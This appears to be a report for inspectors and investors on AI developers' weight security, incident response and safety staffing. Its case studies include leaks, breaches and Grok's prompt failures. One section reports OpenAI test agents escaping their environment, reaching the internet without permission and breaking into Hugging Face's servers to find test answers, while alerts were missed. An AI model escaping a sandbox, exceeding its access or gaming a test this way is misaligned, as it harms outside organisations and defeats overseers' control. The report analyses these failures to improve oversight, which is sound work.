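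In January 2024, a Mistral model that became known as "Miqu" leaked from a customer with early access. RAND lists running the model on a customer's own machines as one of the five settings in which a developer has to protect weights. This is common among companies that sell to banks or governments, which often don't want their data to leave their premises. A contract can make the customer liable for a leak but can't undo it. An inspector should therefore ask for a list of everyone outside the company who has ever received a copy of the weights, and what each must do to protect it.

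The best-documented insider case involved trade secrets, not model weights. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. He downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. Meanwhile he was running his own AI company in China.

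In August 2026 the judge acquitted Ding of economic espionage but upheld the conviction for theft of trade secrets. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found that the evidence did not prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. The judge's description makes the case more worrying for an inspector, because it means a disorganised thief moved confidential files to a personal account for most of a year at Google, which has one of the world's most experienced security departments.

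In the OpenAI case, prosecutors accuse an engineer of hiding a recording device in a meeting room used by executives. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the engineer joined the company in July 2025 and that staff found the device on 30 September 2026, plugged into a port behind a television. OpenAI fired him, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, and his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027.

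OpenAI said it had no indication that an employee accused of placing a recording device had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to the Associated Press' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026). The company also said it had evidence that he planned to plant more devices. His lawyer wrote in a bail request that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors objected that this treated the investigation as finished, but a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026).

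If the accusation is true, the device threatened the confidentiality of executives' conversations, which the newer RAND scale covers. It also matters for weight security, because a spy could use such conversations to learn who has access to the weights and where the company keeps copies. Prosecutors date the planting to around 28 September, according to 凤凰网, so staff found the device after roughly two days. SL3 requires routine sweeps for unauthorised devices in the places that hold weights. The discovery is evidence of a working control if it came from a sweep of that kind, but it was luck if somebody just happened to look behind the television.

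| Case | Age of company at the time | What got out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, LLaMA | 19 years | Weights | Complete copies given to outside researchers |
| Mistral, "Miqu" | under 1 year | Weights | A copy given to a customer with early access |
| Google, Ding | 23 years | Chip and software secrets | Uploads to a personal account went on for months |
| OpenAI, recording device | 10 years | Nothing confirmed | Alleged misuse of an employee's access to a restricted room |

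Of the four cases, only Mistral's involved a new entrant. But four cases are too few to rank companies, and the way they came to light makes small companies look safer. Google and OpenAI have more to steal and more staff who might steal it, but also more people watching for theft. A start-up that keeps no record of downloads could lose its weights without finding out. The two leaks support a narrower conclusion, that a nineteen-year-old company and one less than a year old lost control of their weights in the same way.

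### What developers claim about their own security

In 2025, all four developers discussed here made public claims about weight security, but in terms that are hard to compare. Only Google DeepMind tied its claim to RAND's scale, saying it had implemented SL2. This claim is modest and therefore believable. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company recommends SL2 for a model that gives significant help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, because society could adapt to a leak and stronger security would slow innovation. It recommends SL4 for a model that can automate AI research, on condition that the whole field adopts it.

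DeepMind's position on weapons is open to question. SL2 does not cover threats from insiders such as Ding, who worked at DeepMind's parent company. Defences against a new pathogen can take years to build, whereas a copy of a model can spread in an afternoon. Protecting weights does hold back innovation, but the public bears most of the risk.

Anthropic uses its own scale of AI Safety Levels, so its "ASL-3" doesn't mean RAND's SL3. In 2025 it said it was highly protected against most attempts to steal its weights, including those by organised criminals and corporate spies. However, its policy dated 14 May 2025, shortly before it activated ASL-3, excluded insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. With that exclusion, Anthropic's claim falls between SL2 and SL3. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, compared developers'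 2025 frameworks with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It credited Anthropic with defining which attackers its standard covers, but found that the measures were high-level outcomes without actionable, measurable protocols.

OpenAI said in 2025 that it had sufficiently minimised the risks but did not say which attackers it could stop. Its framework gives only illustrative examples of security controls, according to the Future of Life Institute. Without these details, the claim is almost impossible to disprove, so investors and regulators can learn very little from it.

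xAI made a stronger claim than Google, on less evidence. It said its security was good enough to prevent theft by "a motivated non-state actor", a description that includes the criminal syndicates of SL3. The Future of Life Institute's summary of xAI's August 2025 framework mentions safety training, filters and instructions to the model, but no measures to protect weights. A company that took two months to cancel a leaked key that spring is also unlikely to have mastered SL3, which includes every control of the two levels below it.

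The Institute found no published safety framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. All three publish the weights of many of their models, which partly explains the lack of published frameworks.

Newer statements have not made developers much easier to compare. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that some developers had committed to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public commitment on security. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each denied losing any weights, OpenAI in a statement about the recording device and Anthropic in one about the intrusion by Cathedral. Each statement covered a single incident, so neither shows how well the company would withstand a different attacker. The people who wished to be named in the draft SL5 standard include OpenAI's chief information security officer and several Anthropic staff, but nobody from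 xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek. The list was unfinished, and taking part proves little about a company's present security, but it suggests which companies are planning for the higher levels.

Companies have some reason to say little about how they protect model weights, since a detailed account would help attackers. But without revealing much, they could publish the security level they aim for, the attackers their defences aren't meant to stop, and the name of an outside firm that tested them. In a study of the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House, the companies scored an average of 17% for weight security.

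### What an inspector can check

With the company's consent, an inspector can learn more in a few days than the company has published. The inspector first asks for a list of every copy of the weights, including old versions, backups and copies held by cloud providers. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops. SL2 requires weights to stay on servers, so finding one such laptop disproves a claim to SL2 or higher.

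The next thing to check is how many people can read the weight files directly. The company should take this number from its access system rather than estimate it, and needing a week to produce it is a bad sign. The type of access also matters, because an engineer who can use the weights only through restricted software is a much smaller risk than one who can copy the files to any machine.

The most informative test is a staged theft. The company creates a dummy file as large as its real weights and protects it the same way. A trusted employee with ordinary research access then tries to move it to an outside account, while the inspector times how long it takes somebody to notice. RAND first includes attempts to take the real weights at SL4, but the dummy version is cheap enough for a company at SL2. To claim SL3, a developer should stop the transfer or raise an alarm before it finishes, since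 in a real theft a later alarm would come after the weights were gone.

Customers and small investors rarely get this kind of access. They can still ask which attackers the developer's security claim covers, whether those include employees, and who last tested the claim. A developer that won't answer even under a confidentiality agreement has probably not done the security work needed to support its claim.

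### Developers that publish their weights

RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once its developer has made it public. A company that publishes every model it trains can therefore do without many of the controls above, and it would be unfair to mark it down for not guarding files that anyone can download. This exemption applies only to models the company has already released.

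An open-weight model is secret for weeks or months before release, when the developer should be testing it for dangerous abilities. If it leaks during that time, the developer can no longer choose to withhold it. Some developers also publish their smaller models and sell access to their best ones. Mistral had already released open models when its unreleased model "Miqu" leaked. Under California's frontier AI law, large developers must describe how they secure unreleased weights.

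Publishing model weights makes tampering more harmful. If an intruder alters the training data or the weights before release, everyone who downloads the model gets the altered version, and the developer can't force them to replace it. Thiergart and colleagues include tampering among the threats their standard should address, while RAND's scale covers only theft and copying. An open-weight developer therefore needs strict control over who can change its training systems, and should publish a digital fingerprint of each official file so users can check their downloads.

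User data needs the same protection whether or not the weights are public. DeepSeek released the weights of R1, but its publicly accessible database also exposed private chat messages and secret keys. When a company releases its weights, the inspector should spend less time on controls against copying them and more on the security of the training systems and the chatbot service.

### A worked example: a developer with 150 staff

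A hypothetical company of 150 people meets SL1 and expects to finish its first near-frontier model in a year. It rents all its computing power. Sixty researchers can read the weight files, several of them keep copies on their laptops, and two engineers handle security. The board wants to know what SL2 and SL3 would cost.

RAND gives no figures for the costs, saying only that they rise significantly from level to level. The figures below are illustrative assumptions that a board should replace with its own. They are based on a full cost of $400,000 a year per employee.

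| | SL1 (now) | SL2 | SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| People who can read weight files directly | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| Time from the start | – | 6 to 9 months | 18 to 24 months |
| Research time lost each week | – | 60 hours | 200 hours |
| Extra security staff cost per year | – | $1.6 million | $5.2 million |

Most of the work for SL2 is ordinary. The company finds and deletes stray copies, moves the weights to a few monitored servers and keeps the encryption keys in a separate system. It gives everybody two physical security keys, at about $50 each, for a total of $15,000. It also pays an outside firm to attack its systems and sets up a channel for reporting flaws. RAND expects qualified security staff to be available at all times. With six people, each can be on call one week in six, although an outside service would probably have to monitor the systems at night.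 Hiring is likely to take longer than any of the technical work. If each researcher loses an hour a week to the new rules, the company loses the equivalent of one and a half full-time researchers.

Under SL3, fifty of the sixty researchers lose direct access to the weights and have to run their experiments through software that prevents them from copying the files. Building that software might take four engineers six months. Sensitive operations need approval from more than one person, and the company has to monitor its own staff for misuse, which requires legal advice and tact. If the fifty researchers each lose four hours a week, the company loses the equivalent of five full-time researchers, or one in twelve. This is the least certain figure in the table. Good software could halve it, and a clumsy approval system could easily double it.

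The company can't do all of this alone, because it doesn't own the data centres. *CloakLM* notes that developers usually train models on uniform, tightly controlled clusters but run them for customers on rented chips in many places. Each place holds a copy of the weights. The company needs contracts that require its providers to guard the buildings and search for unauthorised devices, and it may have to use fewer providers. A customer of this size has limited bargaining power, so it should settle these terms before signing a contract for computing.

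Including the five researchers' lost time, valued at the same rate, SL3 costs about $7.2 million a year. That is under 4% of a $200 million training run but 36% of a $20 million one, so whether a company can afford SL3 depends more on its budget than its age. Growth also adds work. If the company doubles to 300 people during the project, it will have to vet and train 150 newcomers while it is still changing the rules for existing staff.

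RAND generally advises companies to complete one level before paying for the next, but to start slow items early when time is short. This company has a year, so it can reach SL2 before the model is finished, but not all of SL3. It should still build the restricted software now, while only sixty people would have to change their habits. In two years there may be twice as many, with a large collection of scripts that read the weight files directly. Until SL3 is in place, the board can reduce the risk by refusing to give customers or outside researchers complete copies of the weights. This would have prevented both the LLaMA and "Miqu" leaks, and the company would lose only some early sales.

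## Testing how a developer handles incidents

Even a developer that passes every check on its passwords, suppliers and weights will eventually have an incident. Handling one has five stages: the company detects the problem, contains it, notifies the people affected, repairs the cause and publishes what it learned. The stages overlap, since customers often need a warning before anyone knows the cause. Outsiders can judge some of this from the dates of a company's notices, and an inspector with access can check the rest.

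### What to ask for at each stage

| Stage | What to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Logs for the past year; the last ten serious alerts and what staff did about each | Outsiders found most of the past incidents |
| Contain | The name of the person on call tonight, and what that person may shut down without asking | Only a founder can stop a training run |
| Notify | Contacts for every customer, and a record of whose data is stored where | Staff need days to work out whom to warn |
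| Repair | Reports on past incidents, with an owner and a finishing date for each repair | Nobody tested whether the repair worked |
| Publish | Public accounts of past incidents, to set beside the internal ones | The public account leaves out earlier warnings |

Developers need to keep logs long enough to investigate incidents they discover late. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI traced unwanted activity by AI agents it was testing to 20 April, three months before it understood what they had done. A company that deletes its logs after thirty days could not have traced the activity back that far.

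A written plan is weak evidence, because anyone can download a template. The inspector should ask when staff last rehearsed the plan and what they changed afterwards, then run a short exercise. For example, the inspector could phone the person on call on a Saturday evening, say that a stranger is using a customer's key, and time how long the company takes to cancel the key, list the other customers at risk and draft a warning. Some laws set deadlines for such warnings, but a company that can't identify whose data it holds will struggle to meet them.

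Incident response is worth testing on weekends. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intruder moving through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend in July. Hugging Face then changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests its weekend coverage had been thinner than on weekdays.

When Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Few plans would have anticipated this problem. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, which it ran on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days. An inspector can ask which tools a developer would use in an investigation and whether anyone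 has tried them on real attack records.

### Security incidents and harmful model behaviour

A security incident involves unauthorised access to systems or data, but harmful model behaviour can occur while every system is working as designed, for instance when a chatbot encourages a user to self-harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) covers both by defining an incident as an event involving the use of an AI agent that directly or indirectly causes harm.

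Many companies send security and safety incidents to different teams, much as Thinking Machines keeps separate addresses for outside reports. Security staff contain an intruder by cancelling credentials, while safety staff withdraw a model, change its instructions or switch off a feature. Safety staff may have no list of people to notify, because the person harmed may never have used the product.

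The division between security and safety teams breaks down when a model causes a security incident. An inspector can test for this by giving both teams the same hypothetical case, in which an agent under test has found a password and used it to enter another company's system. Both teams should name the same person as responsible, and that person should be able to stop the agent's test. If each team assumes the other would deal with it, the company has found a serious gap before a real incident.

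### Fireworks AI's two breaches

Fireworks AI runs models for other companies. Its customers published enough dates to follow an incident through most of the stages, but Fireworks is not a frontier developer, so its problems are not evidence about frontier developers as a class. Fireworks was founded in 2022 and had 304 employees in August 2026, according to Bordeaux (2026). It had more than 10,000 customers to warn, or over thirty per employee.

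The timeline below combines Notion's log of events with the timeline that David (2026) assembled in *Fireworks AI Breach* from the companies' notices and Uber's filing with a state attorney general.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks discovers unauthorised use of its internal credentials and begins containment | 0 |
| 7 October | An intruder uses compromised credentials to read Uber drivers' data | 1 |
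| 9 October | Uber learns of the breach and cuts its data connections | 3 |
| 23 October | Criminals attack a cloud provider that hosts Fireworks' research machines | 17 |
| 24 October | An intruder reaches Fireworks' development machines through that provider | 18 |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders reached a small set of data, which turns out to be test data | 27 |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that customer data may be affected too | 31 |
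| 8 November | Fireworks confirms which of Notion's data was affected | 33 |
| 9 November | Fireworks publishes an updated notice, and Notion contacts its affected customers | 34 |

The intruder read the Uber data a day after Fireworks discovered the misuse, so a warning on 6 October might have let Uber close the connection in time. Uber's own alerts did not fire. The intruder was using valid credentials, which made the activity hard to tell from ordinary use, so Uber depended on its supplier to warn it.

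Fireworks said in its first bulletin that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data. By 9 November, it had found that the first breach affected secrets, datasets and incomplete models in a limited set of accounts. The first statement may well have been honest, but "no evidence" can mean either that investigators searched the records and found nothing or that they had not searched yet, so a customer should ask which one is meant.

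Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) describes a similar experience. The company disconnected its systems by the morning after the first warning and deleted its data from Fireworks a day later. It learned only afterward that the affected files included transcripts of its customers' conversations with Notion AI. Notion had treated a reassuring message as if it were bad news, which is good practice for any customer.

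On the public record, the second breach does not prove that Fireworks failed to repair the first. The second intruder came through another company's systems, so replacing every stolen credential would not necessarily have kept them out. Fireworks has not explained how anyone obtained the credentials used in the first breach. It linked a criminal group to the early October incident but gave no information about who was responsible for the later one, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

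The second breach shows that machines at an outside provider could still reach Fireworks' customer data eighteen days after Fireworks discovered the first breach. A thorough repair covers every place where the same kind of loss could happen, though eighteen days is not long to find and fix them all. An inspector should be able to learn from the incident record whether Fireworks had listed those machines by 23 October and whether the provider warned Fireworks that day.

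Fireworks hired outside investigators, notified law enforcement and published a correction that made it look worse, but the speed of its containment is harder to defend. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, relays a warning from Google's security researchers about criminals who steal access to AI models and resell it. Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, so a company that takes three days to warn a customer can cost that customer a lot of money.

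### Grok's four failures in a year

xAI's chatbot Grok answers users in public on the social network X, so its failures are unusually easy to date. The first two involved the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot before each conversation.

In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction soon after they pointed it out, and a senior engineer blamed an employee who had made the change without approval.

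On 14 May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that one question was about a baseball player's statistics and that the episode lasted a few hours. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. According to Gizmodo, the company said the change was made at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported xAI's explanation less than 43 hours after the change.

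That is a quick response, and the exact time means xAI kept usable logs. But xAI admitted that someone had bypassed its existing review of prompt changes, three months after a similar failure. It promised extra checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, and it published the prompts on GitHub. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. Grok had also questioned the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not made clear whether the same change was responsible.

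Less than eight weeks later, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic abuse. xAI deleted posts and restricted the chatbot that day, and apologised on 12 July. It said a software update had restored old instructions for sixteen hours, including one not to fear offending people who are politically correct. The May promise concerned employees who evade review, and it did not stop a faulty update from reaching the public. Publishing the prompts was also little help if instructions could reach Grok by another route.

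The fourth failure came from a product decision. In late December 2025, X made it easy to alter other people's photographs with Grok, and users produced large numbers of sexualised images of women and children. xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers on 9 January, about two weeks after the surge began. It did not announce a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothes until 14 January. A person on call with authority to switch off the feature could have stopped the harm in minutes, so this response is much harder to excuse than the one in May.

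| Incident | Time to response | Explanation | Promised fix | Whether it held | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025, prompt shielding Musk and Trump | Soon after users noticed | An employee acted without approval | Instruction removed | No; a similar change followed in May | No public action known |
| May 2025, "white genocide" | A few hours; explanation within 43 hours | Somebody evaded the review process | Stricter review; published prompts | Failed to prevent July's failure, which had a different cause | No public action known |
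| July 2025, antisemitic posts | About 16 hours; full explanation after 4 days | An update revived old instructions | Old code removed and system restructured | Doubtful; Grok posted Holocaust denial in French that November | A Turkish court blocked some content; Poland said it would complain to the European Commission |
| December 2025 to January 2026, sexualised images | About 2 weeks to the first limit, 3 to the wider block | Lapses in safeguards, and misuse by users | Limits on editing pictures of real people | Not fully; Reuters reporters still obtained such images weeks later | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok; Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations |

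xAI usually found an immediate cause and removed it. Its weakness was in the repair stage, because it did not ask early enough what else could change Grok's behaviour without a test. An inspector should look for that question in a company's internal reports. If a report ends with "the employee didn't follow the process", somebody should have gone on to ask why the system allowed it.

### OpenAI's forum and the intrusion at Hugging Face

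Established developers have mishandled incidents too. Early in 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024.

OpenAI's reasons were that the intruder had taken no customer or partner data and appeared to be a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. These are good reasons not to alarm customers but weaker reasons not to involve the police, who could have checked whether the company was right about who was responsible. A 2023 comparison of AI companies by their publicly known break-ins would have left this one out.

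The second case was larger, and OpenAI's own models caused it. In July 2026, the company was testing how well two models could find and exploit security weaknesses. Agents running on those models escaped the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

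| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | By this date agents have reached the internet without permission; around the same time an internal OpenAI team sees such access and messages between agents |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to the test and advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over an internal system, and shut it down |
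| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity tests |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents enter parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose models were responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

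Hugging Face detected the intruder early in the week of 13 July and disclosed the incident by Thursday, in both cases before OpenAI did. It also reported the matter to law enforcement. When OpenAI called on 20 July to report credentials it had found, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it told the victim the same day and the public the next. But it took OpenAI nine days from the first entry into Hugging Face's systems to reach that understanding, and it had missed three chances to act before then. Responders saw the damage on 5 July, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages to one another. An internal team had received part of the evidence in May and security staff had received another part in June, but nobody seems to have connected the two in time.

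OpenAI is now adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its safety incident plan, which sets out who must respond and who may pause a test. It also gives staff thirty minutes to confirm that a serious alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. An inspector could ask any developer for a rule like this, because it settles in advance what an engineer should do when the evidence is unclear. Under such a rule, staff would probably have stopped the test after the alert of 27 June.

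OpenAI also claims in its technical report that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be true, but OpenAI fitted the claim to an incident it had already studied. A staged test with an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour would be better evidence.

OpenAI's later accounts of the incident revealed facts that its first statement left out. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The later timeline shows that the alert that led to this discovery came three days after Hugging Face had gone public, and concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. An investor who read only the first statement would have thought that detection had worked. By late July, Hugging Face had produced a 23-page analysis, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points,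 according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI published its full report, which included the missed warnings, on 26 August.

Regulators responded more slowly than the companies, but they were persistent. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reported that fifteen state attorneys general demanded in early August that OpenAI preserve its records. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena later that month, and California's followed around the start of October, according to *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball). *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier, had also served a subpoena. California sued two weeks later.

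### Measuring speed and recurrence

To compare companies, an inspector needs measures that mean the same thing at each one. Hours to detection should run from the first harmful event to when someone at the company recognises it as an incident. If the measure ended at the first alert instead, OpenAI would have detected its agents' attack on Hugging Face two weeks before it began. Recording the time of the alert is still useful, because a long delay between alert and recognition points to poor judgement or unclear authority rather than missing tools.

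"Hours to notice" is the time from when the company recognizes an incident to when the first warning reaches the people affected. The inspector should time the public announcement separately, since a company may have good reasons to warn customers privately while it fixes a vulnerability. Recurrence is the share of incidents that repeat a cause the company had already promised to fix. The inspector has to define causes fairly broadly, because almost no incident will count as a recurrence if "an employee changed the prompt" and "an update changed the prompt" are treated as unrelated.

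| Incident | Start to recognition | Recognition to telling those affected | Recognition to public notice | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forum, 2023 | Unknown | Staff told by April 2023 | About 15 months, through the press | Unknown |
| xAI's Grok, May 2025 | A few hours at most | Under 2 days | Under 2 days | Similar prompt change in February |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | About 2 days | Up to 3 days | Up to 3 days | None known |
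| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | 9 days | Same day | 1 day | Three missed warnings since May |
| Fireworks, first breach | Unknown | 3 days for Uber | First notice in early October; wider scope after 34 days | Second breach after 18 days, by another route |

These figures can't be used to rank the companies. Thousands of people could see Grok's posts within minutes, so xAI had help with detection that Fireworks lacked. OpenAI's nine days come from its own detailed report, whereas Fireworks' missing figures may be better or worse. With only one or two incidents per company, one badly handled incident could change the order. An inspector with access should take the median across every incident from the past two years, then look separately at the slowest case, because it usually does the most damage.

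A developer's age does not explain the pattern either. Hugging Face and OpenAI are both about ten years old and were on opposite sides of the same intrusion, but they took very different amounts of time to detect it. xAI, the new entrant in the table, explained its May failure faster than OpenAI disclosed the forum intrusion, but xAI repeated its mistakes.

### Why companies that disclose more look worse

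Suppose two developers each have twenty incidents in a year. The first keeps good logs, finds sixteen of them and publishes twelve. The second finds five and publishes one. A newspaper that counts public incidents would report that the first company is twelve times as dangerous, although both had the same number and the second missed fifteen. This disclosure bias affects any comparison built on public reports, and it makes developers look worse for keeping good logs and for finding and publishing incidents, which are the practices an inspector wants to see.

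One company may know of more AI agent incidents than a public catalogue contains for the whole industry. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases from several sources and models. In November 2026, California alleged that OpenAI had told the attorney general's office of more than eighty losses of control during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The two figures are not directly comparable, because METR counts only cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention.

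The lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of refusing to hand over details of all the incidents it knows about, though no court has yet decided whether that is true. Other developers will notice that OpenAI published the fullest report and is the one facing subpoenas, and some lawyers will advise them to write less down. Regulators can weaken that incentive by penalising concealment more heavily than the incidents themselves.

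A count of incidents is much more useful alongside the number of runs examined. According to a summary by TechFeed, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, across six runs, in which its models had reached the live systems of outside organisations. That is about one run in 23,500. Anthropic published the result on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first statement, and Meta disclosed similar behaviour by its own models within weeks. A developer that reports no such incidents should be able to say how many runs it examined, because a count of zero is meaningless if it examined none.

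The inspector should therefore ask for the complete internal list, including near misses such as the alert of 27 June, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. If a company of several hundred people has an empty list, it has almost certainly not been looking for incidents. If the list has entries, the inspector can check it by taking a few alerts from the raw logs and seeing whether they appear on it.

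Customers and small investors can't demand the list, but they can find out who first disclosed each known incident. Wiz revealed DeepSeek's exposed database, and a newspaper revealed the intrusion into OpenAI's forum. Hugging Face and Fireworks announced their own breaches. OpenAI disclosed its own part in the Hugging Face intrusion, but only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. When outsiders repeatedly disclose a developer's incidents first, a buyer should assume there are other incidents that nobody has found.

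## Counting safety staff and checking their authority

OpenAI's on-call staff let the agents' test continue after the 27 June alert, and a better monitoring tool would not have changed that decision. An inspector therefore also needs to know how many people at a developer work on safety and what they have the authority to stop, but companies publish little about either.

### Which jobs count as safety work

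Four kinds of job have a fair claim to be counted, but companies draw the boundaries differently.

| Job | Typical work | Why counts differ |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability testing | Measuring whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, or escape control | Outside firms may do it, so the testers aren't on the payroll |
| Alignment research | Finding out whether a model does what its developers intend, and training it to | Some companies treat this as ordinary model training |
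| Misuse monitoring | Watching for customers who abuse the model, and banning them | The total may include large numbers of contractors |
| Information security | Protecting weights, systems and user data | Any software company would employ most of these people |

The inspector should ask for four separate staff counts, because a developer with forty security engineers and nobody testing for dangerous abilities could truthfully report a single total of forty safety staff.

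The best-known estimate of total safety staff comes from a Bloomberg column, Olson's (2026) *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, in what she called a rough estimate. Mentat notes that the count leaves "safety role" undefined. The number of employees is also uncertain, because the two published headcounts for Google DeepMind differ by about 1,600, enough to change the ratio by roughly half a percentage point.

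Estimates for a single company can be even further apart. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200, while LongtermWiki, an online reference site, gives about 30 safety researchers for 2024. OpenAI grew a great deal between the dates of the two figures, but the smaller one probably also covers only people who studied the long-term risks of very capable AI. Each figure could be right under its own definition, but comparing either with a rival's total is useful only if that total uses the same definition.

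Some outsiders have looked for substitutes for staff counts. The newsletter *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* compared job advertisements and found that Anthropic had the most open safety roles. OpenAI was not publicly hiring for its alignment team, and its "safety" vacancies were mostly in traditional security, so whether it appeared to be hiring for safety depended on whether information security counted as safety. Job advertisements also count vacancies rather than staff, so a fully staffed team would score zero.

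Published research is another substitute. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* calculates the share of companies' research that concerns safety, though its author admits that this share has a dubious connection to what they really want to know. Staff who monitor misuse rarely write papers, and a company can publish a lot of alignment research without applying it to its products.

### What five developers told the Future of Life Institute

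The company survey in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) asked developers for the name and purpose of each team working mainly on technical safety research, along with the approximate number of full-time researchers and research engineers. It asked companies to assign each person to one main team, which prevents double counting. Five of the nine companies in the index returned the survey.

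| Developer | Teams named | Number given |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards "and more" | None |
| OpenAI | Safety Systems and Alignment, with eight subteams and projects | None |
| Google DeepMind | Left blank | None |
| Meta | A preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team; an AI security team | None |
| Z.ai | Safety Center | 10+ |
| xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral | Did not return the survey | None |

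Only Z.ai gave a number, and it doesn't quite fit the question. The survey was mainly about research into areas such as dangerous abilities and human oversight of AI, but Z.ai described its Safety Center's work as immediate product safety, such as filters and preventing users from bypassing the model's refusals. A company could have ten people doing useful work on filters and nobody doing that research.

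OpenAI named Johannes Heidecke as the person in charge of Safety Systems and Mia Glaese as the person in charge of Alignment, so investors know whom to contact. But a list of eight subteams and projects could cover eight people or eighty. These large companies know how many people they employ, and publishing the total number of safety staff would reveal nothing useful to an attacker. They may fear that journalists would use it to calculate the share of employees who work on safety.

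The data is poorest for the companies that most need checking. Mistral and DeepSeek did not return the survey, and the index does not cover Moonshot, Safe Superintelligence, Reflection AI or Thinking Machines. A customer or regulator dealing with any of them should ask the company directly for the four numbers, which a firm of fifty people can provide in an afternoon.

### Why a percentage misleads

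Suppose company A has 100 employees, 5% of whom work on safety, and company B has 5,000, 2% of whom do. Company A's share is more than twice as large, but it has only 5 safety staff, while company B has 100. Both have to test each new model in the same four areas, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Each area needs two people, so that the work doesn't stop when one is ill. Watching for serious misuse around the clock takes at least five more, which brings the minimum to 13.

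| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 100 | 5,000 |
| Share working on safety | 5% | 2% |
| Safety staff | 5 | 100 |
| Needed to test four risk areas | 8 | 8 |
| Needed for a round-the-clock watch | 5 | 5 |
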